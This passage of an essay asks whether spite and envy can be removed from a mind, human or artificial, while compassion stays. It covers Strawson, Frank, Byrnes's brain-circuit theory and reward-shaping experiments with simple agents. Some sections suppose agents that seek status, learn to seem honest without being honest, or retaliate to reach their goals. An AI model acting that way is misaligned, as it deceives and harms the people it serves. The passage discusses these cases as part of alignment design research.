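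Harris supports his objection with an argument from the philosopher Peter Strawson. He asks whether we could have the feelings that morality requires if we felt no strong aversion to someone who had tortured a person we love. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) is about free will, but it also gives a reason to think that resentment is hard to separate from gratitude.

Strawson starts from the fact that we care a great deal about other people's attitudes towards us. As with the ruined scarf, whether we resent a harm depends on the attitude behind it, and whether we feel gratitude depends on whether someone meant to help. When we are open to such feelings, we treat the other person as a participant in a relationship with us. The alternative, which Strawson calls the objective attitude, is to see someone as a case to manage, treat or train, as we may see a person who is severely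 deluded. Strawson thinks this attitude excludes resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and the kind of love two adults have for each other. If giving up resentment towards everyone means taking the objective attitude to everyone, we would also lose gratitude, forgiveness and that kind of love.

The last step of the argument is weak. Someone without resentment doesn't have to take the objective attitude, even if that attitude may exclude resentment. Anna could believe that Clare had snubbed her on purpose, hold her responsible, and ask her to apologise, while feeling disappointed rather than resentful. The philosopher Gary Watson suggested in 1987 that Gandhi and Martin Luther King were like this. They confronted people who did wrong and demanded better of them, apparently without vindictiveness.

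Resentment and gratitude both depend on caring how others regard us, but it may still be possible to weaken one and leave the other intact. Researchers could test this by following people through therapy meant to help them forgive a serious wrong, and measuring whether they become less grateful as they become less resentful.

Strawson's argument gives even less reason to think that people would lose compassion if they lost resentment. He says that the objective attitude can include pity and some kinds of love, so even someone who accepts his whole argument can believe that compassion would survive. A doctor, for example, can feel for a deluded patient without resenting the patient's insults.

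Strawson distinguished between whether we could give up these attitudes and whether we should. He thought it practically inconceivable that people would adopt the objective attitude towards everyone all the time. If we did have a choice, he added, we would have to decide by weighing what human life would gain and lose.

### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), gives a different reason to keep troublesome emotions. He imagines that Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. If Jones prosecutes, he will get it back but lose $300 in earnings by spending a day in court. If Smith thinks Jones cares only about money, he will expect to get away with the theft. If he knows Jones would be too angry to let the matter drop, he will leave the briefcase alone. Jones's anger would make him act against his interests after a theft, but it protects him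 by making the theft less likely.

Frank makes a similar argument about loyalty and love. A person who would leave as soon as somebody slightly better came along is a risky partner, but a person in love can credibly promise to stay. This is an argument for keeping attachment, whether or not it has to include jealousy.

The protection works only if other people can tell what someone is like. Suppose that 20 people a year have a chance to steal Jones's briefcase. If he doesn't get angry, five steal it, and he loses 5 × $200 = $1,000. If he is visibly the type to prosecute, only one person misjudges him and steals it, and prosecuting that person costs him $300. But if nobody can see what he is like, five people steal it, he prosecutes them all, and he loses 5 × $300 = $1,500, which is $500 more than he would lose without his anger.

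People seem able, to some extent, to predict who will cheat. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let small groups of students talk before each student decided privately whether to cooperate with the others or cheat them. After half an hour of conversation, the students did better than chance at predicting who would cheat. However, they could discuss the game and make promises, so they may have been relying on what was said as well as on any visible signs of emotion.

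Frank's argument is about dispensability, one of the five claims people make when they call a motive modular. It doesn't show that vengefulness is inseparable from compassion or loyalty, since someone might lose their desire for revenge and keep both. The loss would matter because of how other people responded. If Frank is right, people without anger would do well in a short test among strangers who knew nothing about them, but would start to suffer once others found out that they lacked it.

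This also means that something other than vengefulness could deter Smith. If Jones had insurance that covered his costs of going to court, or if the state prosecuted thieves whether or not he took part, Smith would have a reason to leave the briefcase alone even if Jones stayed calm. Similarly, a contract can partly replace loyalty. The case for keeping vengeful emotions is therefore strongest where laws and contracts are weak.

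### Sentiments too deep to remove

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue in *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023) that some emotions are too much a part of human psychology to be morally condemned altogether. Olson (2023), reviewing the book, gives their provisional list of "natural emotions" as envy, jealousy and pity, along with amusement, anger, contempt, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, regret, shame and sorrow.

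D'Arms and Jacobson's argument depends on two properties of the concerns behind these emotions. A concern is deep if people can't get rid of it, or could do so only with great difficulty or harm. It is wide if it appears in many different commitments and tendencies. For example, people's concern about what others do and why shows in their anger and in much else. D'Arms and Jacobson claim that when a concern is both deep and wide, it gives people genuine reasons to feel and act, so the emotion that goes with it is sometimes fitting. On their view, envy can be fitting even if a virtuous person wouldn't feel it.

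Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, objects to inferring what people have reason to care about from what they naturally care about. D'Arms and Jacobson say that if only something as extreme as totalitarian indoctrination could eliminate a concern, this supports the claim that the concern provides real reasons. But the difficulty of removing a desire does not show that it provides such reasons. Olson gives the example of xenophobia, which may be just as persistent. D'Arms and Jacobson accept that critical reflection can undermine some human tendencies, and Olson asks why it couldn't also undermine the desire to retaliate.

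These objections seem right, but the argument also fails to show that the emotions are inseparable. A concern can be too deep to eliminate but still easy to weaken. Few people could completely stop caring what others think of them, but many care less as they get older.

If one concern lies behind many commitments, removing it would change them all. But because the concern is broader than any one emotion associated with it, someone could lose the emotion and keep the concern. A woman who never got angry could still care why her colleague had lied to her, and trust him less afterwards.

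D'Arms and Jacobson might reply that she has lost more than it appears, because they think the goal of anger is retaliation, so a feeling without that goal isn't anger. Olson finds this hard to believe of parents, who often get angry with their children without wanting to retaliate. If he is right, anger occurs without a desire for revenge in most families. D'Arms and Jacobson's view implies that these parents either feel some other emotion or have a retaliatory motive they don't recognise. Unless they have such a hidden motive, the dispute is about what to call the feeling, and someone who wanted firmness without revenge could be content with either answer.

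The argument is also explicitly about human beings. Yao notes that D'Arms and Jacobson think natural emotions give reasons to all normal human beings and only to them. The argument implies nothing about an artificial agent that never had those emotions.

### Removing the passions or moderating them

The Stoics would have rejected the idea that an emotion is worth keeping because it is natural. They thought that anger, envy, grief and pity are linked because all depend on the same mistake, the belief that things outside our control, such as wealth, reputation and other people's conduct, are truly good or bad for us. They concluded that we should correct the mistake and be free of all the passions, rather than put up with the bad ones for the sake of the good ones. In *On Anger*, Seneca adds the practical point that anger is easier to keep out than to control once it has taken hold.

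The Stoics still expected the wise to care about other people, and allowed the wise certain "good feelings", including joy and goodwill. In *On Mercy*, Seneca says that the wise will help someone who is weeping without weeping themselves. The training experiment that Singer describes gives this idea some support, because people were less distressed by others' suffering after training in compassion than they had been after training in empathy. But they presumably still believed that illness and bereavement were bad for the people in the videos, which a strict Stoic would deny.

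Aristotle thought we should moderate most passions. In his view, a good-tempered person gets angry with the right people, for the right reasons and to the right degree, while someone who never gets angry is foolish and won't defend himself or his friends. Douglas similarly proposes adjusting emotions instead of eliminating them. He interprets Aristotle as saying that virtue consists partly of emotional dispositions, which people acquire through habit and later refine by thinking.

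Aristotle made exceptions, however. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that some passions, including envy and pleasure at others' misfortune, are bad in themselves and so have no right amount. He contrasts both with righteous indignation, which is pain at someone's undeserved good fortune. So Aristotle would have Anna keep her indignation at an unfair promotion and lose her envy of a fair one. His advice assumes that she can. If a sense of fairness can develop only from envy, as Byrnes once conjectured, a child brought up without envy might never acquire the indignation.

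Douglas is more tolerant of envy. He says too much of it often makes people behave badly, but a little can spur them to great achievements. Aristotle had a separate word, usually translated as "emulation", for something like benign envy, and this may be what Douglas wants to keep. But if benign and malicious envy come from the same pain, Anna would have to keep the pain and learn to respond to it only by working harder.

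## Steven Byrnes's proposed circuit for compassion and spite

The Stoics and Aristotle were advising people who already had the passions, but someone building an artificial agent could decide which ones it will have. Steven Byrnes, who once conjectured that fairness arises from the same reactions as envy, has since proposed a specific mechanism for compassion and spite. He hopes it will show how to give an agent compassion without spite.

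### Drives and desires

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts life with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, is wired largely by genes. It produces the rewards and punishments from which the learning subsystem learns. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* uses this division to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another. Their learning subsystems are built similarly, but different things reward them.

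In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from desires. An innate drive is a circuit in the steering subsystem that produces reward. He uses "reward" as in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to get a high score. The reward is a signal in the brain, which eating cheese may cause, and not the cheese itself. A desire is a learned idea that seems good because it was in mind just before a reward. Wanting a nap and wanting world peace are both desires.

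Anna's genes can't contain a desire for Clare to fail, because they contain no information about Clare. Anna has to learn that desire, and according to Byrnes she could also unlearn it. He thinks brains keep updating desires throughout life, so a desire lasts only while it still predicts reward. If he is right, removing the drive behind spite would gradually remove spiteful desires even from an adult who already had them.

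Drives also don't have to match the motives people have names for. One drive may lead to several desires, in which case a designer can't remove one of them by editing the drive without affecting the others.

### The circuit step by step

Byrnes set out the mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). It has to solve a difficult problem. When Anna realises that Beth is upset, the knowledge is in her cortex, in a form that depends on everything she has learned. How could a circuit that her genes wired before she was born respond to it? His answer has four steps:

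1. Simple detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices, touch and ways of walking, and switch on a signal that means "I am thinking of a person".
2. For a fraction of a second, Anna's brain simulates how Beth seems to feel, and the steering subsystem receives the result.
3. Anna's arousal, meaning how alert and keyed up her body is at that moment, sets the strength of her reaction.
4. A "friend or enemy" parameter determines whether Beth's pleasure is rewarding or unpleasant to Anna.

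The detectors alone would work only when somebody was present, so Byrnes adds a learned predictor. He uses spiders as an example. The brainstem may have a crude detector for scuttling things, but people also tense up when someone tells them there is a spider behind them. A predictor has learned which thoughts tend to accompany the detector's response and can now set off the same response by itself. Similarly, Anna's "person" signal can switch on when she merely thinks about Beth.

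The part of the cortex that represents feelings normally has to match the state of one's own body. In the second and most original step, Byrnes proposes that the "person" signal briefly diverts attention from the body. Anna's representation of feelings then settles into whatever best fits her other thoughts, which are about Beth. If Beth looks miserable, it settles into misery. A predictor that learned to recognise misery from Anna's own experience now responds to Beth's, and because the "person" signal is on, the steering subsystem can register the misery as someone else's.

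This predictor must learn only while Anna is attending to her own body. If it also learned while she was attending to Beth, it would get many examples in which Beth had a headache and Anna didn't, and it would stop responding to other people's pain. Byrnes's circuit also needs a separate predictor for how another person affects us. If Anna's manager often shouts at her, she will tense up when he comes in, even if he is in a good mood.

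Arousal tracks how much is at stake. Byrnes feels friendly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but he reacts more strongly to his boss's feelings. The whole mechanism can be summarised in a formula that is simpler than his account:

reward = c × g × f × p

Here c is 1 when Anna is thinking of a person and 0 otherwise, g is her arousal, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and p is the pleasure that person seems to feel, with suffering counted as negative. Byrnes doubts that arousal only multiplies the other terms, because very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

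Like the welfare tradeoff ratio, the product g × f sets how much Anna cares about someone's welfare and can be negative. But Byrnes's formula describes what trains her desires, while the ratio describes her choices.

### How much is conjecture?

Byrnes says he becomes less confident as the account goes on. He is sure of the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the learned predictors. He feels fairly good about the brief simulation of other people's feelings, but calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". He has since revised the account in a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

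Nobody has found the cells that would carry the "person" signal or the friend-or-enemy parameter. Byrnes guesses that both are in the hypothalamus. He also guesses that the parameter consists of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as he says the cells for hunger and fullness do. If so, silencing the "enemy" cells in an animal might also make the "friend" cells more active. In an artificial agent, the designer could set the parameter directly.

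Some animal experiments fit the theory. Byrnes cites a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, in which rats freed a trapped rat only if they were on friendly terms with it. But he notes that rats may do this without simulating another rat's feelings, for instance if they find the squeaks of a contented rat rewarding. The evidence for spite is even weaker, because he couldn't find clear evidence on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, as opposed to threatening or attacking them on the spot.

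A reader of *Social drives 1* raised several apparent counterexamples, including compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes replied that the parameter depends on which aspect of a person we are attending to, and can flip within a second or two. His example was someone who, in the same sentence, condemns Genghis Khan's massacres and admires his leadership. The reader also mentioned guilt about acts that nobody will discover. Byrnes answered that people can believe they won't be caught and still have some of the gut reaction of being found out.

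These replies are plausible, but they make the theory very hard to test by observing behavior. If the parameter can flip whenever attention shifts, the theory can fit almost any reaction to an enemy. The reader complained that Byrnes seemed to keep adding parts to the theory, and suggested experiments such as recording the brow and cheek muscles while people think about a rival's good and bad qualities. Byrnes acknowledged the risk of inventing explanations after the fact, but doubted that such experiments would settle anything, because he could explain either result. He would rather trace the wiring from the brainstem's face detector and examine the cells it connects to.

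### Four rewards

Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and by whether that friend or enemy is thinking about the person receiving the reward at the time.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: Anna wants her friends to be happy | Approval: Anna wants her friends to like and admire her |
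| Enemy | Schadenfreude: Anna wants her enemies to suffer | Provocation: Anna wants to pick fights with them |

Byrnes had expected the desire for approval to need a separate mechanism, but concluded that it didn't. The circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face us or says hello, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about us. If Beth smiles as she catches Anna's eye, Anna's reward comes from Beth's pleasure at seeing her. After many such moments, Anna comes to want to be liked.

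In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says that the motives in the friend and enemy rows probably depend on different groups of cells, although they work in similar ways. Within each row, the motives in the two columns come from the same circuit in different situations. If he is right, someone might be able to weaken schadenfreude without weakening sympathy, but weakening the circuit behind sympathy would also weaken the wish for approval.

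Yet some people seem to care a lot about others' welfare and little about what others think of them, while other people do the reverse. Byrnes thinks this depends on when the circuit fires. Suppose it fires 100 times a week in each of two women. One hardly notices people in the background but responds strongly to eye contact, so somebody is thinking about her on 80 of those occasions, and she mostly learns to want approval. The other avoids eye contact because she finds it overwhelming, but she notices people across the room. Somebody is thinking about her on only 20 occasions, so she mostly learns sympathy. Halving the circuit's output would halve the rewards for both approval and sympathy in each woman.

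Byrnes suggests that the second pattern is common in autism. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that autistic boys cared about other people's feelings, though that study didn't test how much they wanted approval.

A designer could therefore give an agent sympathy without a wish for approval by controlling its experience. Byrnes notes that an agent with this circuit could acquire sympathy by watching videos, but not a wish for approval, since nobody in a video is thinking about the agent. The separation would last only until people began to praise and criticise the agent, because the circuit would then start to reward it for their approval.

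### Status-seeking and norm-following

Byrnes hopes to leave status-seeking out of artificial agents and keep the motive to follow social norms. In his theory, both develop from the reward for approval. People who enjoy their friends' approval learn to seek admiration and to avoid blame. They also begin to imagine what their friends would think even when nobody is watching, and to take pride in being honest or helpful.

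He could omit the reward for approval and leave an agent with sympathy alone, so the two are separable in that sense, but he thinks such an agent would be dangerous. If it wanted only to increase pleasure and reduce suffering, it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He argues that in people, the reward for approval counteracts this tendency by leading them to respect others' preferences and follow norms.

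Byrnes's best hope of getting the norms without the status-seeking is to influence what the agent becomes proud of. He describes two ways a man might come to take pride in knowing about wine. He might become an expert to impress friends who admire wine experts, or he might love wine, come to admire people who know about it, and then take pride in being like them. Byrnes suspects that an agent that learned its values the first way would become a status-seeker, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest.

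He prefers the second way, in which a designer would give the agent an innate dislike of confusion and a pleasure in understanding things, hoping that these develop into pride in being honest and clear with people. Byrnes admits that the plan is convoluted and that he is unsure how the last part works in humans. The separation would happen during learning, which a designer controls less than the reward function, the rule that determines the agent's rewards.

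He also worries that norms learned from approval depend on some chance of getting caught, and so might not restrain an agent much more powerful than everyone around it. He concludes that such an agent could have robust virtues, but wouldn't acquire them automatically.

One kind of status-seeking, the pursuit of dominance, may be easier to leave out. Byrnes suspects that a separate drive to be feared leads people to seek dominance, and he sees no use for that drive in an artificial agent. According to *Social status part 2/2*, the drives to be liked and to be feared each vary greatly in strength between people. If the two drives depend on separate circuits, a designer could omit the drive to be feared without weakening the drive to be liked or the norms that grow out of it.

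### Fixing the parameter at "friend"

In 2022, Byrnes guessed that jealousy and schadenfreude had a different circuit from compassion. He was worried about fairness, but he also thought that adult social emotions might develop together, so that removing envy would damage the others.

By January 2026 Byrnes had revised this view. He now says that the circuit behind schadenfreude and picking fights is separable from the one behind compassion, and that a designer could reduce the first to zero and raise the second beyond the human range. But he expects side effects, perhaps with workarounds, calls the situation "a bit of a mess", and still doubts whether the change is wise. He also allows that other good and bad social drives may be impossible to separate.

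Byrnes no longer lists jealousy among the things the first circuit produces, and none of the four rewards specifically concerns a rival. He also no longer considers envy a social instinct. If Sally has a carton of juice and Anna can't have one, Anna is frustrated because seeing it reminds her of drinking juice. She would be just as frustrated if a shortage left her usual packed lunch without juice. But when Sally has the juice, Anna associates her with the unpleasant feeling, and so may start to see her as an enemy.

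On this account, a designer couldn't remove the pain of envy without removing frustrated desire in general. But if Anna could never see Sally as an enemy, the pain might not turn into hostility. In that case, the designer could remove malicious envy even if it started from the same pain as benign envy.

The simplest way to remove schadenfreude and provocation is to make the friend-or-enemy parameter, f, always positive. Suppose Anna's arousal, g, is 2, and f is 1 for Beth and −1 for Clare. Beth is happy (p = 3) and Clare is miserable (p = −3).

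| Change | Anna's reward from Beth's happiness | Anna's reward from Clare's misery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Arousal halved | 3 | 3 |
| Negative values of f raised to 0 | 6 | 0 |
| f fixed at 1 | 6 | −6 |

Halving arousal weakens both compassion and schadenfreude. Raising the negative values to zero makes Anna indifferent to Clare. Byrnes's edit goes further and makes Anna want to relieve Clare's misery.

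Even so, the edited agent could neglect people. Byrnes lists five reasons why sympathy may fail:

- We aren't thinking about the person.
- We don't see them as a person at a gut level.
- We see them as an enemy.
- They seem unimportant.
- We wrongly believe that they are doing well.

Fixing the parameter removes only the third. It may even make the other four more tempting, because a sympathetic agent finds someone else's suffering unpleasant and can relieve that feeling by looking away as well as by helping. Byrnes thinks people often look away for this reason, and that the reward for approval helps stop them, since they like to think of themselves as compassionate.

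The agent would also sympathise with people who treated it badly, and would want their approval. Byrnes acknowledges that people can manipulate anyone who cares about them by displaying the right emotions. An agent that could never come to see a cheat as an enemy would presumably be easier to manipulate this way. Byrnes suggests that designers could choose whose approval an agent wants, perhaps with software that recognises particular people on video, but the cheat could still exploit the agent's sympathy.

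Byrnes thinks such an agent could still stand up to a bully, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would give it enough reason. In Frank's example, prosecuting the thief costs Jones $100 more than dropping the matter. If the prosecution prevents another $200 theft, someone who gives the next victim's loss at least half the weight of his own has a reason to prosecute, even without anger. But an agent whose parameter is fixed at "friend" would also care about what the prosecution did to the thief. If it gave his suffering as much weight as the victim's loss, it might let him go.

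### Emotions the agent has never had

Byrnes's main worry about the edit is that leaving out a bad emotion could damage the mechanism that produces the good ones. In the second step of the circuit, a predictor detects other people's feelings, which it learns to do from the agent's own feelings. If the agent has never felt spite, the predictor has had no examples of it and may not respond when someone else is spiteful.

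The theory that Tully and Petrinovic used to explain paracetamol's effect on empathy has a similar implication. The agent might still understand spite as it understood chess or the weather, much as psychopaths can understand people without caring about them. In Byrnes's theory, this kind of knowledge is in the learning subsystem, and the steering subsystem produces no reward until something translates the knowledge into a signal it can use.

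But it isn't clear how much would be lost. The circuit for compassion and spite only needs to detect whether the other person is pleased or displeased, and an agent without spite would still have both feelings. If Clare is resentful, the agent can register that she is unhappy. It is more troubling when somebody enjoys being spiteful. Suppose Anna, whom the agent has marked as a friend, is gloating over Clare's failure. The agent would register Anna's pleasure and find it rewarding, and unless it also thought about Clare, it would have no reason to object. An agent that simulated Anna's feelings perfectly would have the same problem, because it would also find that she was enjoying herself.

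Byrnes considers three remedies. Designers could include spite at a very low level. They could include it only during training and then remove it, but the ability to recognise spite might then fade too, if desires fade once they stop predicting reward. Or they could leave it out and supply the missing signal another way. An agent that watched many videos of people would need a concept of spite to predict their behaviour, and programmers could try to find that concept inside the agent and connect it to the reward function by hand. Nobody has built such an agent, so we don't know whether any of the three would work.

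### Separable drives without evolved modules

Byrnes thinks that the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, with some differences in its layout and settings, and that people learn physics and psychology from experience. He rejects the view, held by many evolutionary psychologists, that people inherit specialised mechanisms for reasoning about particular subjects, such as other people's minds. He therefore doubts that a designer could write an agent's concepts of human emotions by hand. A designer could easily list the emotions, but the agent would have to learn how each relates to sights, sounds and situations.

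Byrnes can still hold that drives are separable because he locates them outside the cortex, in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks these regions contain specialised circuits that genes build in roughly the same form in everyone. He cites the isolation and reunion cells that Liu and colleagues found in mice as evidence that loneliness has one such circuit. The evidence against modules in the cortex, such as the face area that also responds to cars, doesn't count against this view.

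A specialised circuit may still have several functions. Byrnes gives the example of a group of hypothalamic cells that responds when an animal is undernourished. He says these cells cause hunger and make food rewarding, but also reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Silencing them to cure overeating would therefore affect these other functions too. The mouse cells that Lee and colleagues stimulated also affected both mating and aggression. If the cells behind human spite also have several functions, removing them might have effects that no one could predict from a list of four rewards.

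One commenter objected that these circuits probably differ greatly between people in their organisation, strength and function, so there is no standard human brain to copy. Byrnes replied that adult jealousy comes from an innate circuit, essentially the same in everyone, interacting with what a person has learned, which varies. The two turned out to agree about much of this, and differed mainly on how much learning makes jealousy vary. Byrnes does think that innate drives vary in strength, and hopes to explain much of human personality this way. His view therefore implies that people share a common layout of circuits but differ in how strong each drive is. If that is right, a designer could change the strength of one drive without redesigning the whole system.

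The AI researcher Jacob Cannell accepts that some emotional circuits are innate, but thinks there are fewer than Byrnes supposed. He thinks reactions such as guilt and status-seeking emerge as people with a few simple drives learn about the world. Byrnes replied that he had no strong view about how complex the innate drives were. He was open to the possibility that a single circuit produces schadenfreude, revenge and pride, but leaned towards doubting it.

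Byrnes's later theory moved some way towards Cannell's position, since it derives compassion, status-seeking and much of norm-following from one circuit. The more Cannell is right, the less a designer can achieve by editing drives. For example, if guilt and status-seeking both emerge from a general wish to avoid punishment, a designer can't remove one and keep the other by adjusting the reward function. The designer would have to change what the agent experiences or alter what it has already learned.

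### Kindness and similarity

Another commenter suggested that human kindness may depend on similarity. People care most about other people, less about apes, even less about other mammals, many of which they keep in factory farms, and hardly at all about microbes. If the rule is to be kind to others in proportion to their similarity to oneself, an artificial agent with the same rule would be kind to other artificial agents and might care as little about people as we do about microbes.

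Byrnes doubts that people follow such a rule. Dogs can be friendly to humans and goats, which look, sound and smell unlike dogs. He suggests that people are fond of elephants because of their faces and the way they move. He thinks that the brainstem relies on crude cues, and that its face detector responds mainly to three dark blobs arranged in an upside-down triangle. In an artificial agent, designers could instead use image-recognition software trained on whatever they liked. He thinks it would be straightforward to build an agent that found cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting.

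This is a good reply to the claim that kindness must depend on similarity to the agent itself. But it doesn't explain why human kindness covers some creatures and not others, since people also learn whom to care about. Byrnes says someone may start to care about bees because their friends do. An agent could likewise start with a detector for people and learn to ignore some of them, or to spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He considers both errors serious unsolved problems.

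The brief simulation of feelings may also depend on the two agents having similar feelings, which the commenter didn't mention. Anna can simulate Beth's misery because she has been miserable herself. An agent with very different feelings might recognise a human face easily but still misread the person's feelings.

### Resentment as a programmed response

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that raising an artificial agent in a loving family would not be enough to make it kind. Children raised by kind parents tend to become kind because human genes build in that response to kindness. Genes also build in a tendency to return hatred for hatred, perhaps because our ancestors did better if they rewarded cooperation and punished cheating. An artificial agent would have neither response unless someone put it there.

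Yudkowsky concludes that programmers needn't worry about accidentally creating an agent that hates them for giving it low status, because someone would have to write that reaction into the program. He also thinks it would be easier to program an agent to be kind unconditionally than to make its kindness depend on a good upbringing.

Byrnes likewise thinks that a good upbringing isn't enough without suitable innate drives. His proposal to fix the parameter at "friend" is close to unconditional kindness, but his worry about simulation gives programmers a reason to include a little resentment, which Yudkowsky seems to have assumed nobody would want to do.

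Yudkowsky's argument applies to agents whose programmers write their reactions directly. It is much weaker for language models, which may pick up something like resentment from human writing without anyone intending it. Even an agent with hand-written drives could learn to retaliate if retaliation helped it achieve its goals. It would lack spite as defined here, because it would harm people only when it expected to gain, but its retaliation might look like spite to the people it harmed.

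## Learning agents with hand-written social rewards

A designer can write a small simulated agent's reward function by hand, add or delete one social term, and retrain the agent with everything else unchanged. This is closer to the clean intervention in Woodward's theory of causation than any drug, course of training or breeding programme. The agents are too simple to show how human motives are connected, but they show how behaviour changes when one term is removed.

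### Seeing a need and sharing it

Capuchin monkeys sometimes pass food through a mesh to a neighbour that has none. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) simulates this with two agents, a Possessor that has food and a Partner that doesn't. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at each step, and then stays low until the agent gets food. At each step the Possessor can eat, which makes its own energy high, or pass food, which makes the Partner's energy high. The run ends if either agent spends ten steps in a row with low energy.

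The Possessor's reward is proportional to any fall in its drive, which measures how far its body is from the state it should maintain. The drive is about 3.00 when the Possessor's energy is low and 0.05 when it is high. If the Possessor always eats, its energy stays high. If it passes food instead, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing 2.94, an average loss of 0.29, and gets nothing in return. It therefore has no reason to share, however hungry the Partner is.

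Yoshida and Man compared this Possessor with three others. One could see the Partner's energy but had the same reward. Another couldn't see it, but its drive included half of the Partner's:

D = D_Possessor + 0.5 × D_Partner

The last had the combined drive and could also see the Partner's energy. With the combined drive, feeding a hungry Partner is worth 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47, which is more than the loss of 0.29. If both agents are hungry, eating is worth 2.94 and passing only 1.47, so the Possessor gains more by feeding itself first.

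The two agents with the ordinary reward did not learn to share, whether or not they could see that the Partner was hungry. The two with the combined drive kept themselves and the Partner alive for much longer. Of these two, the one that couldn't see the Partner's energy gave it more food than it needed, while the one that could see it passed food more often when the Partner was hungry. Yoshida and Man (2024) found the same pattern in an earlier version of the study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*.

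The pattern also held in two harder tasks. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor. In the other, both agents moved around an open field, and an agent that had an accident or ran short of energy couldn't move until the other brought it food.

In another experiment, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from the Partner's outward expression. It learned to do this from the link between its own energy and expression, much as the predictor in Byrnes's circuit learns from a person's own feelings. In the corridor, pairs survived for about 350 steps when the Possessor only perceived the Partner's state, and for 2,147 to 2,812 steps when that state affected the Possessor's drive. But both agents expressed hunger in the same way, so the experiment doesn't test Byrnes's worry about an agent that has never had the feeling it needs to recognise.

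Unsurprisingly, seeing a need did not lead to helping, because nothing in the reward made helping worthwhile. The reward is the fall in the drive, so including half of the Partner's drive in its own gives the Possessor half of the Partner's reward. The comparison still separates understanding from caring more cleanly than the studies of psychopathy could, because one agent knew about the need and did nothing, while another helped without knowing when help was needed.

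### Cutting the connection

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built an even simpler agent, which plans ahead but doesn't learn. The planner considers only the agent's own predicted internal state, which includes the partner's energy shortage, weighted by λ. Sanyal also let the run continue if the partner died, so that the agent had no selfish reason to keep its partner alive.

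In a one-step task, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20. The agent eats the food if λ is below about 0.91 and passes it to the partner if λ is higher. Eating leaves the agent with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19, while passing leaves them with 0.54 and 0.44. In a longer task, an agent with coupling fetches food from one end of a corridor and takes it to the partner at the other end. This raises the partner's final energy from 0.02 to 0.27 and lowers the agent's from 0.745 to 0.605.

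Sanyal then cut the connection between the partner's state and the agent's own, which reduced the rate of helping from 1 to 0 in both tasks. Feeding false information about the partner's energy into the connection had the same effect. A sham lesion, which left the connection intact, made no difference. After the cut, the agent behaved like one that had never had the connection. The planner and the available actions were the same throughout.

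Helping could also disappear without any damage. When Sanyal made living and moving use more energy, the agent never rescued its partner, even with λ at 1. An observer judging by behaviour might have concluded that the partner's state no longer affected the agent.

Sanyal acknowledges that setting λ to zero removed the only route by which the partner's state could affect the agent's choices. The result therefore leaves open whether seeing a need could lead a more complex agent to help. Neither Sanyal nor Yoshida and Man gave their agents any envy or spite, so their experiments show how to add concern for others, but not whether that concern would remain if a hostile motive were removed.

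### Envy and guilt in separate agents

In an earlier experiment, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) included a hostile motive as well as a kindly one. They gave some agents the envy term (α) of the Fehr–Schmidt model, others the guilt term (β), and others neither. The agents earn rewards at different moments, so each one compares running totals that give recent rewards more weight.

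Groups of five agents played two games in which they collected apples worth 1 point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and they never grow back in an area that the agents have stripped bare. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

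| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt term only | Large improvement | Small improvement |
| Envy term only | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one such agent in five |

In Cleanup, an agent with the guilt term loses points when it is ahead of the others. It can close the gap fastest by clearing waste, which produces apples for everyone else. In successful groups, two of the five agents did this regularly. The envy term gives an agent a reason to fine those who are ahead, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

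Harvest requires agents to hold back, and the guilt term is a poor guide to when they should, because that depends on the changing arrangement of apples. An agent with the envy term fines others as soon as they take too much, which teaches them to take less. When Hughes and colleagues delayed these signals, the benefits disappeared in both games.

The envy term worked best with α at 5. In a group of five, each point of a rival's lead lowers the agent's reward by 5/4 = 1.25. Suppose one rival is 20 points ahead and the other three are well behind. Leaving aside timing, an agent that fines this rival loses 1 point but removes an envy penalty of 25. An agent without the envy term would just lose the point. The fines protected the apples, but they also wasted a great deal of the group's reward.

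Two-player tests showed the effect of each term more directly. In one, an agent could press a button to remove the apples of a player who had started with twice as many, though it would gain none itself. Agents with the envy term pressed the button, and agents with neither term did not. In another, agents with the guilt term gave away some of their own apples.

An agent can therefore share without envy, at least when a designer has written both terms by hand. This doesn't refute Byrnes's early conjecture, which was about whether a sense of fairness could *develop* without envy. Removing envy did no harm in Cleanup, but in Harvest it removed the agents that stopped others from taking too much. Agents with only the guilt term were easy to exploit, and they succeeded in Cleanup only when most of the group had the term.

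### A single dial

Instead of separate terms for envy and guilt, some researchers use a single setting called social value orientation. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took the idea from social psychology. They describe any division of rewards by an angle:

angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

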